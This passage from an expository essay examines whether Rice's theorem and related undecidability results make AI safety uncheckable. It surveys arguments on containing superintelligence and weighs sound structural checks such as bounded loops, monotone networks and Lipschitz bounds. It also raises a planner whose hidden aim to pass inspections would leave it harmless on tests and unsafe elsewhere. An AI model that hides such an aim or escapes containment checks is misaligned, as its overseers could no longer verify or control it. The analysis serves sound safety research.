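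### Other facts about a run

Baldan and colleagues extend these results from functions and running times to many other facts about a run. They start with what they call an abstract semantics, which assigns a value to each program and input, such as the output, the number of steps, or both. It also fixes when two programs count as equivalent. For example, they might be equivalent if they have the same outputs, or if their running times grow at the same rate.

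The main theorem requires an abstract semantics to meet two conditions, which concern building one program into another and interpreting programs:

- **Building in a computation.** Take two programs a and b, and an input x for b. There must be a mechanical way to write a program that first runs b on x and then passes the result to a, along with any further inputs. This program must count as equivalent to a running on those inputs directly. Asperti's proof needed something similar when M ran N before B. Baldan and colleagues call this the strong smn property, after a standard theorem about fixing some of a program's inputs in advance.
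- **A fair interpreter.** There must be an interpreter that can run any program from its text, such that running a program through the interpreter counts as equivalent to running it directly. For running time, this means that the interpreter slows each program down by at most a constant factor.

Whether a fair interpreter exists can depend on the type of machine. Baldan and colleagues report that single-tape Turing machines have one for running time, whereas multi-tape machines seem not to. They describe the single-tape claim as folklore and know of no proper reference for it.

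When both conditions hold, the theorem of the last subsection carries over. Any set that contains every program in one equivalence class and no program in another is undecidable. In particular, a property that depends only on a program's equivalence class is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do.

The proof uses a generalised form of Kleene's recursion theorem, by which any mechanical way of rewriting programs leaves some program equivalent to its rewritten version. Suppose a check accepts every program equivalent to p and rejects every program equivalent to q. We can then use the check to rewrite programs, turning each one it accepts into q and each one it rejects into p. By the theorem, some program a is equivalent to its rewritten version. If the check accepts a, then a is equivalent to q, so the check should have rejected it. If the check rejects a, then a is equivalent to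 p, so the check should have accepted it.

The fair interpreter is needed because a self-referential program must imitate another program closely enough to count as equivalent to it. Any correct interpreter is good enough when equivalence depends only on outputs, but when it depends on running time, a slow interpreter would put the imitation in a different class from the original program.

The generalised recursion theorem implies that no tool can rewrite every program so that its running time grows at a different rate, such as a lower one, even if the tool can also change what the programs compute.

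Here too, a structural check that rejects every program in one class rejects at least one program in every class. Baldan and colleagues describe the wrongly rejected programs as an infinite set of false positives that covers all the values of the semantics. Their example is a check that accepts only programs whose running time grows at least as fast as n³. It must reject every constant-time program, so it also rejects at least one program at every other rate of growth, including exponential growth, which meets the requirement.

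When such a check rejects a program, the program may lack the property or may have been rejected by mistake. Baldan and colleagues conclude that a rejection therefore provides no certain information, since the program could have any running time. If the check concerned outputs, the program could compute any function.

### When the conditions fail

Some facts about a run are too fine-grained for this theorem. Baldan and colleagues give the example of halting after exactly n² + 2 steps. Building a computation into a program or running it through an interpreter nearly always changes the exact number of steps, which makes the theorem's conditions hard to meet, though Baldan and colleagues do not prove that meeting them is impossible.

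The number of different variables that a program accesses during a run definitely fails the condition about building in a computation. That condition requires that if the built-in computation runs forever, the quantity being measured has no value for the resulting program on any input. But a program's text contains only finitely many variables, so the number accessed is well defined even for a run that never ends.

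Some questions about this count are decidable. Suppose a program keeps all its data, including its input, in variables, and we want to know whether it ever accesses one. We can find out by running it for at most as many steps as it has lines. Until it accesses a variable, it has read no data, so the next line it executes can depend only on the current line. If it returns to a line before accessing a variable, it will repeat the same lines forever and never access one.

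A property that fails the conditions can still be undecidable. A universal program, which can run any program from its text, uses a fixed number of variables, say k. Let M first access all k variables, then use the universal program to run N on x, and finally access one more variable. M accesses more than k variables if and only if N halts on x, so "accesses more than k variables" is undecidable by the same argument as for the marked line. The theorem of Baldan and colleagues proves many properties undecidable at once, but a property it does not cover has to be examined separately.

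### Equations between variables

Programmers often justify a program by finding an invariant, which is a statement that is true whenever a run reaches a certain line. Suppose a program sets x and y to 0 and then repeats a loop that adds 2 to x and 1 to y. Then x − 2y = 0 at the start of every round, because the equation holds before the first round and each round adds 2 to both x and 2y. We can prove this from the text without running the program, however many rounds there are.

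In an affine equality, such as x − 2y = 0, multiples of variables add up to a constant. An algorithm can find all such invariants in programs where every assignment sets a variable to a sum of multiples of variables and a constant, as in x := 2x + y + 3. The analysis assumes that a run can take any branch. Michael Karr devised the algorithm, and Markus Müller-Olm and Helmut Seidl later proved that it finds the strongest affine invariant at each point in the program, which implies all the others.

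But if a branch can carry a test such as "x = y" and is open only when the test succeeds, no algorithm can decide whether a given non-trivial affine equality holds at a given point. Baldan and colleagues report Müller-Olm and Seidl's proof of this, which uses the Post correspondence problem. The problem is to choose pairs from a finite list of pairs of words, with repetitions allowed, so that the first words of the chosen pairs, written one after another, spell the same text as the second words. No algorithm can determine for every list whether this is possible.

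Baldan and colleagues obtain the result in another way, by proving that programs of this kind are Turing-complete even under tighter restrictions. A program may set a variable to 0, copy one variable to another with or without adding 1, and test whether a variable equals another variable or a constant. It cannot test whether two variables differ, which seems like a serious limitation because most programs need to do one thing if two numbers are equal and something else if they are not.

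The restricted programs can imitate the missing test with an extra variable z. The branch for "x and y differ" sets z to either x + 1 or y + 1. It then adds 1 to z any number of times, and continues only if z equals x or y. If x is 3 and y is 5, z can start at 4 and rise to 5, which equals y, so the branch can continue. If x and y are both 3, z starts at 4 and only increases, so it never equals x or y and the branch cannot continue. This lets the restricted programs carry out every instruction of a standard Turing-complete machine.

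From there, a variant of their theorem applies, which replaces the fair interpreter with the program's ability to branch on an input and to ignore an input. It covers every non-trivial fact about the values variables can have at a given point in the program. No algorithm can decide in general whether a variable can be 0 just before the program divides by it, whether a variable always has the same value at a given point, or whether the variables can take only finitely many combinations of values there. The dead code result is another instance, because code is dead if the set of values the variables can have there is empty.

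In practice, analysis tools for such programs report only equations that hold but may miss some, a compromise that a later section discusses. The compromise is unavoidable because the equality test, a small addition to the language, makes a solvable problem unsolvable.

### Programs that can run without limit

All the general theorems above assume a Turing-complete language, because their proofs embed an arbitrary program in another one and let it run for as long as it needs. Baldan and colleagues state this assumption and expect their approach to fail for more limited languages, such as those that compute only primitive recursive functions, because one cannot expect such a language to contain a universal program for itself.

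A property can be undecidable even when every program is required to halt. T halts on every input and needs only a loop whose number of repetitions is set before the loop starts. Whether T ever executes its marked line is still undecidable, because there is no largest n to try.

The proofs no longer work if memory, including the input, has a fixed limit. Suppose a program's input, working memory and current position in the code together take up at most S bits. The program can then be in at most 2^S states, and a run without random choices that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same cycle forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the program ever executes a marked line or enters a forbidden internal state by following its run on each of the finitely many inputs until it stops or repeats a state. This may take impossibly long, since 2^S already exceeds the number of atoms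 in the observable universe when S = 300. It is not yet clear whether deployed AI systems are subject to such a limit.

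## Whether Rice's theorem makes AI safety uncheckable, premise by premise

Whether a question about programs is decidable depends on which programs one allows and what one asks about them. The argument that Rice's theorem makes AI safety uncheckable rests on assumptions about both. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. A system's safety depends only on the function it computes.
2. Some systems are safe and others are not.
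3. The systems to be judged form a Turing-complete class, so that an algorithm can turn any program into a system of this class that computes the same function.
4. Checking safety requires one procedure that always halts and is right about every system in the class.

If all four are true, Rice's theorem applies and no such procedure exists.

### Who makes the argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known version in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They consider a machine that runs a program R on an input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world. Containing the machine requires stopping it whenever running R on D would harm humans, and letting it run otherwise. No algorithm can always tell whether running R on D would harm humans. The proof is the same as for the marked line in the previous section, using a program that runs a Turing machine T on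 an input I, with an action that harms humans in place of the line.

Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. They apply Rice's theorem directly to the properties "harms humans" and "displays superintelligence", but they state the theorem for every non-trivial property of a Turing machine and omit the condition that the property must be extensional.

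*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) includes that condition and goes through the premises almost one by one. It defines alignment as a property of the input-output function alone, and shows that the property is non-trivial using one system that always outputs 1 (aligned) and another that always outputs 0 (misaligned). It then applies Rice's theorem to Turing-complete versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Gumbau Mezquita uses the same argument and extends it to systems that rewrite themselves.

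Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites Agarwal and Alfonseca et al. to support the view that nobody can verify alignment once and for all. But Großmann is more cautious about what they proved, noting that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

### A planner and a lookup table

Gumbau Mezquita assumes that safety concerns what a system does, not its source code. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disagrees that Rice's theorem therefore applies to safety. Fox grants that "does not harm humans" is extensional, and therefore undecidable, if it refers only to a machine's outputs, which is how Fox reads Alfonseca and colleagues. But Fox thinks a contained machine must also leak nothing while it computes. For example, if one machine never outputs a certain secret, a second machine could write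 the secret on its tape, erase it, and then do exactly what the first one does. The two compute the same function, but anyone watching the second machine's tape can read the secret, so containment in this stricter sense is intensional.

A thought experiment about two systems, each controlling the valves of a chemical plant, helps to separate the two positions. The first system is a lookup table, like the machine the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list. Block used that machine to argue that behaving intelligently does not prove intelligence. The second system is a planner, which works out each answer by predicting the consequences of its options.

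Safety is extensional as far as harm through outputs is concerned. If the table and the planner give the same output for every possible input, they open the same valves and cause the same harm to the people living near the plant, even though only one of them plans.

However, testing cannot establish that the table and the planner agree on every input. With 50,000 possible pieces of text, there are about 10⁹⁴ different inputs of 20 pieces each, far too many to try. Suppose the two have agreed on a million tested inputs. If we inspect the table and find entries for only those inputs, plus an instruction to close all valves in every other case, we know what it will do on every input. To predict what the planner will do, we need to know its goal. A planner that aims to keep the pressure low and one that aims to pass inspections might behave identically on all million tests but differently on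 other inputs. Their internals are therefore evidence about the untested inputs, even though whether any input leads to harm is an extensional question.

Agarwal's second theorem illustrates how this kind of evidence differs from testing. A classifier with a single weight θ takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. Agarwal counts the classifier as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ may be at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between these two values, so a tester who tries none of those inputs cannot tell which one is aligned. Because n tests always leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, Agarwal concludes that no finite number of tests is enough.

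The example is a little too simple for the purpose, because anyone who knows that the limit is 0.05 can test that input, where the first classifier outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Agarwal's bound depends on choosing the limit after the tester has chosen the tests. More complicated systems have no such obvious test, but the proof still assumes that a verifier learns about the system only by running it. Someone with white-box access to the classifier could read θ and compare it with 0.05.

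### Safety beyond the outputs

Fox's other examples concern the resources a computation uses. In one, an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff and two kinds of collision. A program that takes a minute to find the least bad option computes the same function as a fast program that saves the children, but it is too slow to help them. Fox also thinks a machine is not moral if its computations need a ruinous amount of energy. The planner might meet this standard, but a complete lookup table would not, since there is not enough matter to build one.

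A defender of the extensional view could include these things in the output, for instance by recording with each action when it happens and how much power has been drawn so far. Gumbau Mezquita's phrase "what the system does" arguably covers them already. But Rice's theorem is about functions from inputs to outputs. Behaviour that includes running time requires the finer theorems of Asperti and of Baldan and colleagues, which have their own conditions.

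Hidden aims are a harder case. An aim that changes no output on any input does no harm through the outputs, just as the two cancelling units in network C never affect the distance it computes. It can still matter once somebody changes the system. Networks A and B from the earlier example compute the same function, |x|, with different weights. Let us train both to return 0 for the input 1, using one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1:

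- In A, the active unit's incoming and outgoing weights both fall from 1 to 0.9, so A now returns 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81.
- In B, the incoming weight falls from 2 to 1.95 and the outgoing weight from 0.5 to 0.3, so B now returns 1.95 · 0.3 = 0.585.

The same training step has turned two models that computed the same function into models that compute different ones. Whether a model stays safe when a customer trains it further is therefore an intensional property, since two models with identical outputs may differ in it.

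So Fox is right that some reasonable notions of safety are intensional. Many of these notions are undecidable by the argument in the previous section, although Fox concludes that the question remains open. Suppose the marked line in that section's program T, which always outputs 0, writes the secret on the tape and then erases it. With a suitable encoding, the rest of T never writes the secret. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever reaches such a line, so none can decide whether a program ever writes a given secret on its tape. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues works in the same way, so it does not need the premise that safety is extensional.

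Fox acknowledges that intensional properties can be undecidable. This conclusion is correct, but Fox's proof has a gap, because it treats having a separate algorithm for each number of states as having one algorithm for all of them.

Some kinds of time limit can make a question decidable. No algorithm can decide whether a program runs in polynomial time. But an algorithm can decide whether a program stops within a million steps on every input, because the program can read only about a million symbols in that time, and the algorithm can try every possible beginning of that length. The bus has a fixed deadline of this kind. The question is decidable because each run is limited, and its being intensional would not have been enough without that limit.

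### Which systems count as safe

Under Agarwal's definition of alignment, the two constant functions show that some systems are aligned and others are not. Großmann objects that no fixed definition exists, because people disagree about values and because whether a system counts as aligned can depend on facts outside it. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company optimise how two proteins bind. This is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction. The system still computes the same function, but helping with the task may no longer be acceptable.

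Anyone arguing from Rice's theorem therefore has to fix a standard of harm and a description of the world. Disagreement about the right standard does not then weaken the argument, because any precise standard is undecidable if it depends only on the function and some computable functions meet it while others do not. Doubt that "safe" has a precise meaning is a different reason for thinking safety uncheckable, and it has nothing to do with computability.

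### One weights file in three settings

Whether AI systems form a Turing-complete class depends on what counts as a system. Suppose a developer has one weights file for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces. One forward pass reads at most 1,000 pieces of text, a limit known as the context window. Current models have much longer windows, but this changes only the size of the numbers. The file does nothing until a program runs it, and which function is computed depends on that program.

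A single forward pass takes a text of up to 1,000 pieces and returns a probability for each possible next piece. It always halts, and there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts, so an algorithm that can recognise an acceptable output can decide whether every text leads to one by trying them all. The same algorithm works for all networks of this kind, so the class is not Turing-complete. Agarwal concedes this for deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. For these models, Agarwal's argument relies instead on how much computation checking would take, which a later section examines.

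**Generation up to a fixed length.** The function takes a prompt and returns a reply of at most, say, 500 pieces of text. The system usually picks pieces at random, so we can treat the random numbers as part of the input. This function is more informative about safety than the last one, because 500 pieces in a row may be instructions for making a poison even though no single piece is dangerous. A reply still takes at most 500 forward passes, so there are only finitely many cases to try.

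Even without the limit of 500 pieces, the system's memory still has a fixed limit if each forward pass takes only the last 1,000 pieces as input. An algorithm can then follow a run that involves no random choices until the run stops or starts repeating.

**An agent with unbounded external memory** consists of a model and a program that runs it in a loop, lets it read and write files, and stops when the model produces a certain signal. The function takes a task and the initial contents of the files, and returns the final result. The function has no value for some inputs because the agent never stops on them.

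Undecidability can enter in this setting. If the model's forward passes reproduce the finite table of rules of a universal Turing machine, and the files serve as its tape, the agent can run any program that somebody puts into its files. No algorithm can then take arbitrary file contents and decide whether the agent will ever perform a given harmful action. The weights are the same as in the other two settings and only have to supply the finite table, because the loop applies the rules repeatedly and the files provide the memory.

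Agarwal cites several proofs that transformers are Turing-complete under certain conditions. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but a particular trained model may not have them. A model that misapplies a rule once in a million steps can't reliably simulate a Turing machine through a long computation.

Real storage is also finite, so every question about reachable states is decidable in theory, though this does not help in practice. Treating the memory as unbounded is still a reasonable idealisation for an agent whose operator can keep adding storage.

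### What the theorem for recurrent networks assumes

Recurrent neural networks contain a loop. They read a sequence one element at a time, applying the same weights at each step to the new element and the activations from the previous step. In *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) prove that every non-trivial extensional property of these networks is undecidable, which is a version of Rice's theorem. Their main example is robustness, meaning that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output.

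The theorem applies to what Dantsin and Wolpert call RNN machines. These have infinitely many registers, each able to store a whole number of any size, and they calculate with exact fractions. An RNN machine can add vectors, multiply a vector by a matrix and apply ReLU, as a network does. It also has four instructions from the abacus machine, an older model of computation. These instructions halt the machine, set a register to 0, add 1 to a register, or subtract 1 from a register. The last two can jump to another instruction when they do not apply.

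The abacus instructions are Turing-complete by themselves. To show that RNN machines can compute every computable function, Dantsin and Wolpert convert the input into a whole number, run an abacus program on it, and convert the result back. Running the abacus program doesn't use the network operations. The theorem would still hold without them, so we learn little about networks as such from it.

A recurrent network on an actual computer has a fixed number of activations, each stored with a fixed number of digits, so an algorithm has only finitely many internal states to check. Dantsin and Wolpert note that their result leaves room for algorithms that test restricted classes of networks.

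Gumbau Mezquita agrees that checking one fixed finite structure is decidable, but argues that finiteness alone does not guarantee decidability. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a given condition holds in all finite structures. The proof describes the run of a Turing machine as a grid of time steps and tape cells. If the machine halts, some finite grid contains the whole run, but nobody knows in advance how large that grid must be. Asking about hardware of every possible size therefore reintroduces unbounded memory, though a developer who knows what hardware the system will run on does not have to ask about every size.

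### One system or all of them

The remaining premise is that we need a single procedure for every system. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk disputed it soon after Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that developers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers routinely predict what a specific piece of code will do, and they can write code that is easier to verify.

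Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI systems impossible to confine, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". Alfonseca and colleagues' own paper illustrates this limit with busy beavers, which are Turing machines that write as many symbols as any halting machine with the same number of states can. No algorithm recognises all busy beavers, but one exists for any fixed number of states, although its complexity has to grow without limit as that number increases. The Max Planck Society's press release correctly reports that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would do harm, but its title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes much further.

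Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection. They argue that verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. They add that restricting the machine would make it useless for problems such as epidemics or climate change. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, because the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary.

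CSER has the better argument about the programming language, because almost all software is written in Turing-complete languages, including programs whose behaviour is trivial to predict. The point about arbitrary subroutines is stronger. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, R can be one fixed program, and only the machine T and the input I inside its data change. If a system runs whatever code it finds in its input, knowing everything about that system does not give us a general way to predict which inputs lead to harm. This applies to an AI agent that downloads and runs software.

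But the developer can change the design. If the agent stops every subroutine after a million steps, you can find out whether a subroutine finishes by running it for that long, and the proof no longer works. The developer could also let the agent run only code that passes a sound check. Alfonseca and colleagues do not rule this out, because their definition of containment requires the control algorithm to allow a program *if and only if* it is harmless. An algorithm that blocks every harmful program and some harmless ones fails this definition, although it prevents all the harm. They write that in the best case we must accept a small but positive error rate, but with a sound check, all the errors can be harmless programs that it blocks.

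Agarwal describes the same choice as a trilemma. No procedure can be sound, accept every aligned system and always run in a reasonable time, but any two of these are possible together. In an experiment, Agarwal trained a small two-input network to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. A fast and sound method confirmed this for a box covering 49% of that region, but not for one covering 64%. Agarwal attributes the failure to the method's incompleteness, but the network may instead violate the condition somewhere in the larger box, since it reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points.

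CSER's reply has limits too. It works best for systems designed to be verifiable, perhaps by assembling them from verified parts, and gradient descent does not optimise weights for ease of proof. Gumbau Mezquita also emphasises, citing Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that some true statements about a single program have no proof in a given formal system. Ten lines of code are enough for a program that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, although CSER claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. CSER also concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice, and regards this as a major source of risk.

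### Systems that rewrite themselves

A developer who has verified a system may have to start again if the system changes itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general procedure is then needed again, because nobody knows what the system will become. The paper's main theorem on the subject concerns a fixed method of self-modification that turns each program into a next version. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version has the same safety status as the current one.

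Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that no algorithm can tell, for a system already known to be safe, whether its next version will be safe. An example in the same paper shows that this does not follow. Call a program safe if it halts on every input, and let the next version keep the program's output for the input 0 but run forever on everything else. The next version is then never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for every system known to be safe. The theorem holds in this case only because it also covers programs whose current safety is unknown.

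For other methods of self-modification, the claim is true. Suppose the next version runs the program whose number the current version outputs for the input 0, and then outputs 0. A program that always outputs 7,000 is safe, since it always halts. Its next version is safe if and only if program number 7,000 halts, and no algorithm can determine for every number whether the program with that number halts.

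The theorem also requires that if two programs compute the same function, their next versions do too. Gradient descent does not meet this condition. Networks A and B computed the same function, but one training step made them compute different ones, so the theorem does not cover the usual way of changing a neural network.

Gumbau Mezquita further claims that nobody can repeat the safety check before a change, when it would be most useful. But the theorem assumes that an algorithm produces the text of the next version from the text of the current one. A developer can therefore have the system write its next version without running it, apply a sound check, and keep the current version if the check fails. No general procedure will approve every safe change, but the developer only needs enough of them to pass.

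## Structural checks that guarantee behaviour

A developer who wants to vet each new version of a system before running it needs a sound check for a useful property of its behaviour. For programs in general, no structural check can recognise all and only the programs that behave as required. But a check can look for a syntactic feature that guarantees the required behaviour, even though some programs without the feature also behave as required. As an earlier section showed, such a check will accept one program and reject another that computes the same function.

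Simple structural checks can guarantee that a program halts, that raising an input never lowers a network's output, or that a small change to the input has only a small effect. In each case, the basic parts have the property, and the permitted ways of combining them preserve it.

### Loops with a count fixed in advance

Consider a programming language in which a program can set a variable to 0, copy a variable, add 1 to a variable, and repeat a block of lines. A program can return to an earlier line only through a loop of the form "repeat x times". The computer reads the value of x once, when the loop starts, so nothing inside the loop can change the number of repetitions.

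Every program in this language halts on every input. A block without loops executes each of its lines once. If a block always halts, so does a loop that repeats it a fixed number of times. Applying this rule from the innermost loops outwards shows that the whole program halts. An algorithm only has to confirm that a program's text follows the rules of the language to check that the program halts.

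The restriction is less limiting than one might expect. The first section described a program that searches for a number whose double is n, and never stops if n is odd. In this language, a programmer would write "repeat n + 1 times" to try the numbers from 0 to n, and the program would return an error code if none worked.

Still, the language cannot express everything. List all its programs that take one whole number and return another, ordered by length and then alphabetically, and call them P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. Define a function D by

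D(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1.

An algorithm can compute D for every n by finding the program Pₙ, running it on n, and adding 1 to the output. The run always halts. But no program in the language computes D. If Pₖ did, D(k) would equal both Pₖ(k) and, by definition, Pₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible.

This diagonal argument needs only a list of programs that all halt. Any sound check for "halts on every input" provides one, since we can go through all texts and keep those the check accepts. So for every such check, there is some function that an always-halting program can compute, but the check rejects *every* program that computes it. Adding D to the language as a new instruction does not help, because the same argument produces a new D for the enlarged language. For Carpenter and Giacobazzi's property, by contrast, a decidable set of correct programs could include at least one for every function with the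 property.

The missing functions matter little in practice, because computing them takes too long on some inputs. A counted loop can run any other program step by step, for as many steps as the language can calculate beforehand. If some program for D always finished within such a limit, we could run it inside a counted loop, and the language would contain a program for D, which it does not. Since the language can calculate 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, every program for D must take more steps than that on some inputs.

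Some programming languages work on this principle. A type checker is a structural check that reads a program before it runs and rejects it if its parts do not fit together. A reply to the forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* cites Coq and Idris, where a program that passes the type checker is certain to halt. In Idris, this is true only of programs that also pass a separate test for totality.

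### Weights that are never negative

A function is monotone if raising some of its inputs, without lowering any others, never lowers the output. For example, an estimate of a house's price should not fall when the floor area goes up and nothing else changes. Training a network on examples that follow this pattern does not ensure that the network follows it everywhere. Neither does adding a penalty for violations, since the penalty usually applies only at the training examples.

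But if all the weights are at least 0 and every activation function is non-decreasing, as ReLU is, the network is certain to be monotone. The proof takes two lines:

1. If none of the numbers entering a unit falls, their sum with non-negative weights does not fall, and neither does the unit's activation.
2. So if none of the network's inputs falls, no activation in the first layer falls, hence none in the second layer, and so on up to the output.

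The biases can have any sign, because adding the same constant to two numbers does not change which is larger. An algorithm can check the condition by reading the sign of each weight once.

With ReLU, however, this condition rules out many monotone functions. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases from left to right. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is ReLU applied to a convex function. A ReLU network of any size that passes the check therefore computes a convex function.

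Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give the example of √x between 0 and 1, which every such network misses by at least 1/8 somewhere. Suppose a network is never off by more than e. Its values at 0 and 1 are then at most e and 1 + e. The network computes a convex function, so its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, and its value at 1/4 is at most ¾ · e + ¼ · (1 + e) = ¼ + e. The correct value there is ½, so the network's value must also be at least ½ − e. Both bounds can hold only if e is at least 1/8.

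Other activation functions do better. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus bias is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four-layer networks of threshold units with non-negative weights can approximate every continuous monotone function on inputs between 0 and 1 as closely as one likes. But a threshold unit has a slope of 0 on both sides of its jump, so gradient descent can't adjust its weights. Practitioners have therefore mostly used smooth, bounded functions such as tanh.

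Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, found two ways to keep ReLU. The first is to alternate layers of ReLU, which is flat on the left, with layers of its mirror image −ReLU(−z), which is flat on the right. Combining the two approximates a threshold unit. For large c, the function ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − cx)) rises from 0 to 1 within a narrow range around x = 0.

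The second way is to make every weight zero or negative. Each layer then gives lower outputs for higher inputs, and an even number of layers restores the original order. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has weights −1 and −1. It equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that, so it is monotone but not convex. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are again enough to approximate every monotone function.

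All these checks reject some monotone networks. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a monotone network can have negative weights. For example, 2 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x) but has weights of both signs, so it fails every check described here. A single unit could compute the same function and pass, but for some other functions, a network that passes must be much larger. Mikulincer and Reichman describe monotone functions that an ordinary threshold network can approximate with a moderate number of units, while a network with non-negative weights needs a number that grows exponentially with a power of the number of inputs.

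### How far an output can move

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that moving the input by any Euclidean distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. A network with a small Lipschitz constant is stable, because a slight change to its input cannot change its output much.

The weights give an upper bound on this constant. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a layer's weight matrix W is the largest factor by which multiplying by W can lengthen a vector. Biases do not affect distances between activations, and ReLU never increases them. Two inputs at distance 1 are therefore at most ‖W₁‖ apart after the first layer and at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ apart after the second. The product of all the spectral norms is a bound for the whole network, and a computer can calculate it quickly.

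Take a ReLU network with two inputs, two middle units and two outputs, and the weight matrices

W₁ = diag(3, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 3).

The notation diag(3, 0.5) means that the layer multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 0.5, without mixing them. The spectral norm of such a matrix is its largest entry (ignoring signs), so both layers have norm 3, and the bound is 3 · 3 = 9. But the network turns an input (x, y) into

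(0.5 · ReLU(3x), 3 · ReLU(0.5y)) = (1.5 · ReLU(x), 1.5 · ReLU(y)).

The network's true Lipschitz constant is 1.5. It would reach the bound of 9 only if both layers stretched the same input by a factor of 3, but the second layer shrinks the number that the first one stretches.

We can rescale the first network to W₁ = diag(1, 1) and W₂ = diag(1.5, 1.5) without changing its function. The norms are now 1 and 1.5, and the bound is exactly 1.5. A check that accepts a network if the product of the norms is at most 2 is sound for "the Lipschitz constant is at most 2", but it accepts only the rescaled version.

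Rescaling cannot always make the bound equal the true Lipschitz constant. The networks A, B and C from an earlier section all compute |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of norms gives bounds of 2 for A, 4.25 for B and 4 for C. In A, one unit is active for positive inputs and the other for negative ones, but the bound allows for both being active at once. If we multiply the two units' incoming weights by positive numbers c and d, and divide their outgoing weights by the same numbers, the product becomes √(2 + r + 1/r), with r = (c/d)². Since r + 1/r is never less than 2, no such rescaling brings the bound below 2.

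An algorithm could find the exact Lipschitz constant of any ReLU network, because the network's function consists of finitely many straight pieces and the steepest one determines the constant. But there can be too many pieces to check one by one. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even with a single middle layer, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

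*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to networks with two middle layers, where even approximating the Lipschitz constant within *any* fixed factor is NP-hard. Such an estimate must at least distinguish 0 from a positive number. If we apply ReLU to a network's output, the result is 0 everywhere, with a Lipschitz constant of 0, whenever the original output is never positive. Deciding whether an output is ever positive is already NP-hard with one middle layer.

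### From small networks to transformers

The product of norms becomes less informative as networks get deeper, because the excess at each layer multiplies. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, which were small enough to estimate the true constant by trying a fine grid of inputs. With four layers, the product was 33 and the estimate was 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the estimate was about 17. They also developed a tighter bound, calculated for each pair of neighbouring layers from the pattern of active units between them that stretches distances most. For the ten-layer network, this bound was 2,463. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was about 36 million and the tighter bound was about 5 million, but the true constant is unknown.

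A developer can avoid much of this excess by restricting the weights during training. If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, the network's Lipschitz constant L is also at most 1. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which leave distances unchanged in every direction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains how to certify such a network's answers. A classifier gives each category a score and picks the category with the highest. If the input moves by δ, the gap between two scores changes by at most √2 · L · δ. When L is 1 and the winning score leads by 0.5, no change to the input smaller than 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, can alter the answer. Computing this guarantee takes only one forward pass.

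The largest networks of this kind now have billions of weights. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with 1 and 2 billion weights on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The larger one classified 57.0% of the test images correctly, and for 41.2% of all test images its answer was both correct and provably unaffected by any change of size up to 36/255. A change of that size could alter one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, or alter the whole image more faintly. A separate model, trained to give guarantees up to size 1, classified 41.0% of the images correctly, and 22.4% correctly with a guarantee.

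Their networks do not use attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in a text in a transformer. An attention layer multiplies activations at one position by activations at another to determine how strongly the second affects the first. The larger the activations, the more a small change can shift the result, so ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

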